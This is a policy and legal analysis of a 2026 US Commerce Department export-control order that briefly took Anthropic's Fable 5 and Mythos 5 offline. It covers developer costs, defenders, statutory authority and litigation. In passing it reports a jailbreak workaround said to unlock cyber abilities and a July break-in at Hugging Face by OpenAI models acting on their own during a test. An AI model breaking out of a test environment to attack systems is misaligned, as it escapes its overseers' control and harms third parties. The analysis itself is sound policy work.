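The theory fits a model launch less well than it fits earlier decisions, such as whether to build a data centre or start a large training run. By launch day the developer has already paid for training, and it can switch off a hosted model if something goes wrong. Waiting is also expensive when rivals release better models every few months. The theory fits better for customers who rebuild their own software around one model and cannot recover the cost if it disappears.

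There is little direct evidence that the June order had this effect. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this reactive style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research and might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model. But OpenAI announced its launch on the day officials cleared it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put infrastructure spending by the largest AI companies at roughly $725 billion for 2026. Companies presumably made many of those plans before June, but spending on that scale makes a large retreat seem unlikely.

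### What a surprise shutdown could cost a developer

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer expects to earn $10 million a day from a new model. Under a fixed process, it must wait 30 days for a review. It would have spent 20 of those days on testing with partners anyway, so it loses 10 days of sales, or $100 million.

Without a fixed process, the developer launches on time but risks an unannounced 18-day shutdown. A shutdown would cost $180 million in sales and $200 million in contracts with customers who no longer trust the supply, for a total of $380 million. If the chance of a shutdown is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × $380 million. The fixed review costs the developer $100 million, so it is cheaper when *p* is above 100/380, or about 26%.

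The break-even chance moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Cost of review | Cost of shutdown | Break-even chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $380 million | 26% |
| No overlap with partner testing | $300 million | $380 million | 79% |
| No contracts lost | $100 million | $180 million | 56% |
| $500 million of contracts lost | $100 million | $680 million | 15% |
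| Shutdown lasts 60 days | $100 million | $800 million | 13% |
| Review removes only half the risk of a shutdown | $100 million | $380 million | 53% |

The last row may be the most realistic. The basic example assumes that a developer that passes review is safe from a shutdown, but government testing before launch did not protect Fable 5. A fixed process that still let officials shut down a model after review would be worth much less to developers.

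The example also understates the cost of the present system by assuming that developers face no delay under it. At $10 million a day, a 13-day preview like that of GPT-5.6 would cost up to $130 million in lost sales, more than the fixed review. A developer that expected a similar request with every release would prefer the review even if it saw no risk of a shutdown. No one can reliably estimate that risk, because there has been only one shutdown.

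Risk aversion strengthens the case for a fixed review. The calculation treats a loss of $380 million as 3.8 times as bad as a loss of $100 million, but for a company that could run out of money, it would be far worse than that. Economists often model this by assuming that losing half of one's reserves is equally bad whether the reserves are large or small. On that assumption, the break-even chance stays at about 26% for a developer with $10 billion in reserve, but falls to 22% for one with $1 billion and 16% for one with $500 million. Smaller developers therefore have the most to gain from certainty, although the paperwork of a review would also burden them more.

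FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), written during the shutdown, shows the same kind of damage. It kept its median forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. But it cut the low end of its range for the company's market value 90 days after going public from $750 billion to $627 billion, and moved the late end of its range for the share offering from May 2027 to April 2028. The low-end valuation recovered to about $720 billion after Commerce lifted the order. These figures come from one forecaster's model, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, earlier than the model's median date. Still, they show how an order can leave the central forecast almost unchanged but make the worst outcomes worse, which a risk-averse company or investor would pay to avoid.

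### Effects on customers, defenders and allies

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, and FutureSearch left its forecast for the company's coding product, Claude Code, largely unchanged because it ran on those models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the disruption also means that developers and their customers now have to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

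Anthropic later told prospective investors that similar restrictions could recur and do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). These warnings are weak evidence of actual losses because companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus. They also make it hard to separate the effects of the June order from those of the Pentagon dispute.

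Cyber defenders complained loudest. The signatories of the 14 June open letter wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and the heads of several security companies (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that people should assume attackers already have frontier models or something almost as powerful, and that policy binds only the defenders.

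The best figures on what defenders stood to lose come from *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He reports that his colleagues fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had found them. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. Maintainers had patched only 97, about 6%, and Krikorian says the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair flaws. With such a backlog, 18 days without new discoveries may have hurt defenders less than the open letter implies, although the models can also help write the repairs. Neither the signatories nor Krikorian pointed to an attack that succeeded because defenders had lost access.

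Foreign governments and companies learned that Washington could cut off their access to American models overnight. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that allies who build their operations on these models now know they are "at the mercy of a dependency". Competitors quickly used this risk in their marketing. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders, while the Japanese developer Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

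Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order. The order could plausibly have prompted the advertising, but a leading model takes much longer than a day to build. They also note that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have other causes, because the order came so late in the period. The June shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere, but there are no good figures on how many did.

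### The case for fixed rules

Martijn Rasser makes the fullest argument for a standing process in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). He wants Congress to create an agency to apply the same review to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and any other developer whose models raise similar security questions. The usual objection is that companies would capture such an agency and steer it to their own advantage. Rasser replies that without such an institution, one company's unverified claims can already determine what the public can use. Amazon, whose report prompted the June order, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

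Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation. That would weaken Rasser's reply, but the government has not published the evaluation. Rasser's wider argument applies either way, because he holds that even valid evidence of a dangerous flaw calls for a structured process and a proportionate remedy.

Equal treatment also matters because frontier models have similar abilities. Krikorian cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and Mythos 5 is newer than the version tested. But officials who restrict one model and leave a close rival on sale should be able to explain how the two differ.

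Developers also want to plan ahead. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). An adviser to major AI companies described them as "walking on eggshells", wary of asking the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. If companies are that nervous, officials will not hear some warranted complaints. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the system "vibes-based" and said it had nearly stopped new releases. But both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale within two weeks.

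Krikorian argues for codification on grounds of accountability. He wants officials to state a threshold, give a written reason and let the company contest the decision, with independent checks on whether they were right. Even some signatories of the open letter who doubted that regulation was appropriate agreed that any controls should come from scientific evaluation and democratic rule-making, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

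Written criteria would also make retaliation easier to detect. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a licensing regime might be necessary, but that the government's feud with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company. A judge could compare an order with the criteria, and an honest official could use them to show that any other company would have received the same order. Written rules would not always prevent retaliation, however. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under existing statutes, and a federal judge still found one of the designations retaliatory.

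### The case for keeping discretion

Officials who defend the June order base their case on what they believed that night. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official who believed this would not want to wait for a hearing while the public could still use the model.

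Bernanke's reasoning supports a pause here too. Commerce can restore access to a model, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid, so it can make sense to stop access first and gather information later. But this argument depends on how likely an attack is, and the public evidence suggests that officials overestimated the danger of this bypass. The argument also justifies only a short pause, because waiting becomes less valuable as officials learn more.

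Fixed rules may also become outdated. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour more domestic regulation, concede that "heavy-handed rules can ossify a fast-moving field" and entrench the companies that already lead it. Keeping the test secret makes a fixed threshold harder to game, but it also stops honest developers from predicting the result. Gaming is a much smaller problem for procedural rules, because a developer gains little by gaming a deadline for the government's answer.

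A fixed process could favour incumbents, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and test engineers over far more sales. But informal decisions favour large companies too. OpenAI's chief executive could discuss GPT-5.6 directly with the commerce secretary, which few start-ups could do. A fixed process with a high threshold for coverage might well be better for small developers than the present one.

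Some people who dislike the June order might still prefer that Congress not write the power into law. Once in law, a temporary power acquires staff and a budget, and later presidents inherit it. OpenAI had a similar worry about the GPT-5.6 preview. In June FutureSearch gave a 22% chance, up from 10%, to a scenario in which federal restrictions on Anthropic become entrenched. A clear statute would also be harder for a company to challenge than an order that rests on doubtful authority. But informal powers can also last, without anyone having to vote to renew them.

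Open and foreign models escape both the June letter and a fixed review. Krikorian points out that the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the ban. The objection applies to both approaches, but in one respect it is stronger against a review, because a review would delay every covered American model, while the letter delayed two.

The best recent argument for letting officials act quickly and use their own judgment is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models. The break-in began during a test, so a law that covered only releases would not have applied. Officials who had to wait for a 30-day review, or for Congress to amend a statute, could have done nothing useful during the attack. A rule written after the Fable 5 episode would probably not have helped either, because its drafters would have been thinking about jailbreaks by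 outside users.

But the break-in does not show that the existing discretion is adequate. Commerce's June letter restricted which people could use a model, and a similar letter to OpenAI might not have stopped agents that were already acting on their own inside a test. To halt such a test within hours, officials would need a power designed for that and staff who knew whom to call. Rasser proposes giving his agency its own emergency powers, under a statute that would let officials act fast and specify what they had to do next.

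## Checking whether export control law reaches a hosted AI model

Export control law is the only binding power that the US government is known to have used to stop a model release. It gives officials a fairly solid basis for restricting who receives a model's weights, but a much weaker one for restricting who can query a model on an American server. The second kind of restriction took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) noted that Commerce had never before stretched laws on technology transfer to cover the mere use of an AI model.

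### The Act and its regulations

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 without an expiry date. The Act lets the president control exports of "items", which can be goods, software or technology. It also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between users inside a foreign country. BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS can require a licence because of what an item is or because of what someone might do with it. Sensitive items are on the Commerce Control List, which exporters use to check which countries they need a licence to export to. Part 744 of the regulations can require a licence for dangerous uses or users even if the item is not on the list. Commerce did not rely on a list entry when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

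Whichever route BIS takes, it needs an item and an export, and information can be an item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Act defines technology to include information "necessary" for developing, producing or using another item, while the regulations use "required" instead. The plans for a controlled radar part are therefore technology, and an engineer who emails them to Berlin has exported them.

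Showing the plans to a German colleague in Texas has the same legal effect, because it is a deemed export. Section 734.13(b) of the regulations limits deemed exports to releases of technology or source code, and it treats each one as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

### How BIS can act by letter

An exporter normally decides for itself whether it needs a licence. BIS can instead send the company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs one, and the company then breaks the law if it exports without it.

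Congress authorised these letters in section 4813(a)(15) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which directs Commerce to maintain processes for informing people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before they impose new duties. Section 4821 of the same title exempts Commerce's export control work from that requirement, so BIS can send a letter and enforce it the same day.

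BIS keeps the letters confidential, so outsiders find them hard to track. Bloomberg published the text of the June letter, but months later, in October 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still recorded that Commerce had "reportedly" imposed export controls on the two models.

### The citation to emerging technology

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It seems to fit well because it lets Commerce impose interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is almost exactly what an "is informed" letter does.

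But the section applies only to technology the government has identified through a procedure in subsection (a). The president has to lead that procedure with the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Officials must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

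There is no public sign that officials did any of this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been on sale for three days. Commerce might argue that an earlier decision about a broader class of AI technology covers the two models. It might also argue that interim controls can come before identification because they are meant to be fast. That second argument is difficult because the law applies interim controls to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

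The missing procedure mattered because it would have made officials ask whether controls would limit the technology's spread. They would then have had to explain what they gained by withdrawing Fable 5 when, by Anthropic's account, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the most serious result of the jailbreak.

### The citation to military intelligence

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will support military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and any country under the strictest American trade controls, including Iran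 and North Korea.

The rule defines military intelligence narrowly. The user has to be an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. The use has to involve developing, producing, operating or repairing military equipment, or building the exported item into such equipment. If a GRU officer asked Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software, that use would not obviously qualify unless the resulting attack tool itself counted as a controlled military item.

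The order's worldwide scope is easier to defend than it looks. Section 744.22(b) limits BIS's reasons for requiring a licence, but it does not restrict the requirement to exports to the named countries. If a dealer in Dubai might pass goods to the GRU, BIS can require a licence for sales to the dealer. Officials could likewise argue that every foreign account carries some risk of diversion, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere.

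But "specific exports" is a strange way to describe every use of a product by every foreigner. The order also did not restrict Americans, so an intelligence officer could pose as one. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence, but calls it "without precedent" to use these grounds for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country or use.

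The licensing terms in section 744.22 are also a poor fit for ordinary customers. An applicant must tell BIS everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If BIS applied these terms literally, Anthropic would have had to overcome a presumption designed for military-intelligence agencies such as the GRU before it could serve a British hospital.

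The two Democrats and two Republicans who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June raised several of these problems. In twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published, they asked for the factual basis for finding a military-intelligence risk, whether Commerce had followed section 4817's interagency and public notice process, and whether it had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked whether Commerce would use public rulemaking if it planned to apply the control to other developers.

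Asked about interagency review at his July hearing, Kessler said the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported. He may be right about letters in general. Section 4813 requires Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments when it sets up the process for sending letters, but not necessarily on each letter. His answer is less convincing for section 4817, which requires several departments to identify the technology before Commerce can control it.

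### Five ways to share a model

Both citations depend on whether giving someone hosted access to the model exports it. BIS can require a licence only for an export, reexport or transfer, so the order could stop hosted access only if that access counts as an export.

The published extracts from the letter do not mention prompts. The sentence Bloomberg quoted, in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic took this to include hosted access. Lutnick's second letter supports that interpretation. According to the text in Axios, it used the same trade terms, including "deemed exports", when it restored listed organisations' access to Mythos 5. Those organisations use the model as a hosted service.

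The answer under the existing regulations probably depends on what the foreign person receives:

| Transaction | Probable answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends unpublished weights to a server abroad | An export | The model itself leaves the country |
| A foreign employee in the United States works directly with unpublished weights | A deemed export | The employee receives the underlying technology |
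| A user abroad sends a prompt to a model on an American server | Not an export of the model | The user receives an answer, and the weights stay where they are |
| A foreign national in the United States sends the same prompt | Not a deemed export of the model | A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code |
| Someone abroad downloads weights that the developer has already published | Outside the regulations | Published information and software are exempt |

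Even when a transaction is an export, the developer needs a licence only if a list entry, a rule on dangerous uses or an "is informed" letter requires one.

Weights are the easiest case because they are, as Rozenshtein puts it, "the actual technology item itself". Restricting them would affect foreign staff at AI companies but not ordinary users. He warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials, and could make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

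A developer would have one decent argument for letting foreign employees work with weights. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Object code is the version of a program that a computer runs, and people mostly cannot read it, unlike the source code that programmers write. Weights are also numbers that a computer uses and nobody can usefully read, so they look more like object code than like a blueprint. But an engineer with the weights can retrain or modify the model, which is closer to having the blueprint than to running a finished program. Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

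Export control law is much harder to apply to hosted access. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a foreign person's "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Even "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count as a release. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown says companies across the industry relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. An advisory opinion is weaker than a regulation, and BIS could withdraw one, but it had not done so. Anthropic was therefore acting in line with the agency's public advice until the letter arrived.

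Published weights are exempt under section 734.7 of the regulations. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Harvard Law Review suggests that the same exemption gave Anthropic a "plausible out" because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems doubtful, because although millions of people could use the model, Anthropic never published the weights. If Commerce had to prove that Anthropic exported the model itself, the company's better argument was that its customers had never received it.

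### The government's best replies

Commerce has not published a legal defence of the order, but it could make two serious arguments. The first is that people can copy much of a model's ability through its answers. In a technique called distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the replies to train its own model. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, of extracting its models' abilities this way, so it would find it hard to deny that the danger is real.

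The object-code exclusion counts against this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet BIS does not treat sharing object code with a foreign colleague as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review argues that the chance of laborious copying should not turn hosted access into a release either. The comparison isn't perfect, because a well-funded laboratory can automate distillation, and a successful copy could be worth billions of dollars. But distillation takes many queries, so at most it would justify action against accounts that send them in bulk, not a licence requirement for a Canadian lawyer asking a single question.

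The stronger argument is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model gives a user in Moscow working instructions for building a controlled radar, the user has received those instructions just as if an engineer had emailed them. This argument avoids the dispute over whether anyone has received the model itself.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this case in detail. It reports that the Law Reform Institute worked with an export control specialist to test models from four leading American developers on several categories of weapons and military equipment. Without jailbreaks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate. The test concerned the State Department's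 rules for defence articles, not BIS's regulations, although both define controlled information by its content.

On this view the developer is the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even when a user tricked the model. The exemption for published information would cover an answer that repeats a textbook, but might not cover one that combines scattered facts into something new. An answer also does not count as published just because anyone can use the model, since only one user receives it.

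Even so, the theory does not fit the June letter well. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter targeted the models rather than particular answers, and did not name the controlled items that those answers could help someone build. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The order's lawfulness would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

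The theory would also be hard to confine to one company. If a dangerous answer is an export, every developer whose model can produce one already needs to comply, whether or not BIS has sent it a letter. A developer would have to know each user's nationality and location, because it may be legal to give a Canadian in Canada information that a Russian in Russia cannot receive. Just Security argues that companies cannot make these decisions reliably in real time and recommends that the agencies focus on the most sensitive subjects. The theory therefore gives officials a reason to write general rules, but little reason to single out two models from one developer.

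### The weights rule and the remote access bill

Officials and members of Congress had each tried to extend export controls further into AI before June. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The law firm Akin Gump writes in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* that the rule added weights to the control list as entry 4E091. The "E" classifies them as technology, which would have weakened the comparison with object code.

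The AI Diffusion Rule covered only certain models whose developers kept the weights private. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, and Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security still planned to publish a formal notice. A later analysis by the law firm Pillsbury said the notice had not yet appeared and warned that exporters faced some legal risk in the meantime, because the government has five years to bring a case.

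Enforcing the rule would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because the rule covered weights, and a user who sends a prompt receives neither the weights nor the model as a whole. Mayer Brown notes that the rule also left open whether a model as a whole counts as technology.

The Remote Access Security Act would fill much of this gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items it already controls. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency arguably has.

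If the bill became law, a developer could no longer defend itself by pointing out that the weights had never left its server, so an order like the June letter would be easier for the government to defend in court. BIS would still have to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction. Neither description of the bill includes a danger threshold, a deadline or an appeal, so the bill would not make the next order any easier to predict.

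### The lawsuit that ended without an answer

Legion LegalTech came closest to getting a court to decide these questions. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and it built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order covered them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it would ask the court to block enforcement while the case continued.

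Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the main emergency economic powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were, like books and films, "informational materials" that the emergency powers law generally protects from trade restrictions.

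Congress also wrote that protection into the Export Control Reform Act, although Harvard Law Review describes the export regulations as lacking it. Section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code bars Commerce, with some exceptions, from using the Act to restrict exports that the emergency powers law protects, and section 4817(b)(4) repeats the bar for emerging technology. Legion's argument was therefore available against the June order itself, but no court has decided whether an AI model's answers qualify.

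Legion dropped the case once its access returned, so no judge decided whether lifting the order had made the case moot (no longer a live dispute). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane.

The government would have had a good argument that the case was moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute for the court to decide. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, the State Department waited until the appeal was under way to end its policy of denying one applicant's licences to export defence goods. The judges dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. An agency that reverses its policy in time can therefore end a lawsuit and remove an existing ruling.

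Legion could have replied that courts sometimes continue a case when the defendant stopped voluntarily and could easily start again, or when the disputed action always ends before judges can review it. An 18-day order that Commerce remained free to repeat arguably met both conditions. But Legion had its software back and little reason to pay for a test case.

Anthropic had more money and a more direct interest, but it chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that other companies may also get faster and better results by negotiating. This is probably sound advice for each company, but if they all follow it, Commerce can keep using a power that no court has examined.

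### What courts can review

Even a company that wanted to fight would have fewer legal options than usual. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or if the agency ignored important evidence. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts Commerce's export control decisions from the Act's provisions on judicial review and public comment. Certain penalty proceedings are an exception, so a developer might get a formal hearing, but only after it had defied the letter and Commerce had tried to penalize it.

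The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained a similar exemption, and a National Academies study noted that no other major export control law did. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation on the subject, *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*. Congress nevertheless kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018.

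Judges can still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution or acted outside its powers. But a company that argues only that the agency exceeded a statute's limits usually has to show a plain violation. A company challenging controls on hosted access could therefore lose even if the judge found Commerce's definition of an export unconvincing, because the definition might not be plainly unlawful.

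A challenger might find it easier to present the lack of any public identification process under section 4817 as a plain violation, because Congress listed the steps. Commerce could answer that section 744.22, which requires no such process, was enough on its own to support the letter. The challenger would then have to win on the narrow definition of military intelligence or on whether hosted access is an export at all.

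### Building a standing process on the Act

BIS could make its controls on AI more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish technical thresholds under 0Y521, a holding category of the control list, so every developer could see which models concern the government. BIS could also write down when it will send an "is informed" letter and how soon it will reconsider one. It could do both quickly because neither requires a public comment period.

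The same exemption would make such promises hard to enforce. Suppose BIS adopted a regulation that a letter lapses after 14 days unless officials justify renewing it, and officials left a letter in place on day 15 without any justification. Agencies are supposed to follow their own regulations, but the developer could not bring an ordinary claim under the Administrative Procedure Act to make BIS comply. Congress would need to provide for judicial review, at least of deadlines and written reasons, for the process to bind the government as well as developers.

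Export law also cannot keep a model from Americans, who lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check nationality. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future letter would cut off foreign users such as a hospital in Manchester, but American criminals could still use the model.

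## Finding another statute that could support a standing process

Besides export control law, officials could turn to emergency economic powers, supply-chain rules for foreign technology, the Defense Production Act, the two laws the Pentagon used to blacklist Anthropic, or the government's power as a customer. None of these clearly lets the government keep an American model from the American public. Some would let it cut off foreign users, demand information or set terms for companies that sell to it.

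### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad and declare a national emergency. He can then regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

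Under IEEPA, the government would not have to settle whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, which was the hardest problem with the June letter. Officials would need only a transaction with a foreign interest. The Treasury office that runs sanctions already bans some cloud-based services for Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review. But if someone in Ohio subscribes to GPT-5.6, there is no obvious foreign interest, so the law could not support a review of releases to Americans.

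IEEPA's exception for "informational materials" such as books and films, which also limits export control law, might protect foreign access to models. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify. But the Treasury applies the exception to materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after the user asks. The government could therefore argue that a developer is selling a made-to-order service. On that reasoning, IEEPA would apply more easily to hosted access than to weights, which exist before anyone requests them.

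Developers would get little procedural protection. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts noted the government's position that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency. Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. Dozens of emergencies are still in force, including one declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

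### Supply-chain rules for foreign technology

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019, lets Commerce block dealings in information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. Commerce's rules normally give the companies involved notice of a proposed ban and time to respond, which Anthropic did not get in June.

The order is a poor fit for American models because it concerns technology entering the country. It also calls for agencies to decide which "particular countries or persons are foreign adversaries", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on every Canadian and Briton. Commerce could more plausibly use it against a Chinese developer that sells hosted access in the United States. That would cover some companies that the August framework cannot, although the order would be hard to enforce against weights that anyone can download.

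### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reviews its main provisions. The president can make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The president can also forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and compel companies to hand over information.

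President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs and safety tests. Critics said Congress had meant the Act to secure supplies for defence. Nobody challenged the order in court before Trump revoked it in January 2025, so no judge ruled on whether the Act allowed the reporting requirement.

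A reporting rule is still the most plausible use of the Act for AI. Officials could use it to learn which models were coming, but not to delay a launch. Mark and Scher think a generous reading might also let the government require cloud providers to serve vetted customers first or to refuse unvetted ones. They doubt the government could use the Act to restrict a release, because the Act's purpose is to increase the supply of things the country needs.

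Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Act in February 2026 fits that purpose better. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he warned Anthropic that he might compel it to supply Claude without its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A release review would instead keep a model out of use. Officials could try to delay a launch by placing a priority order for most of a developer's computing capacity, but a judge would probably object if the Pentagon had no use for that capacity. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so it is a weak foundation for a standing process.

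### The laws used to blacklist Anthropic

The Pentagon's March designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk relied on two procurement laws. These laws let officials exclude a supplier from certain government contracts, but not stop it from selling to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June while the designation under one of the laws was in force.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

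Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that Hegseth had satisfied neither the definition nor the procedure. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Lin held that an open dispute over contract terms is not sabotage. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating Anthropic's contract at the time. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close". Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

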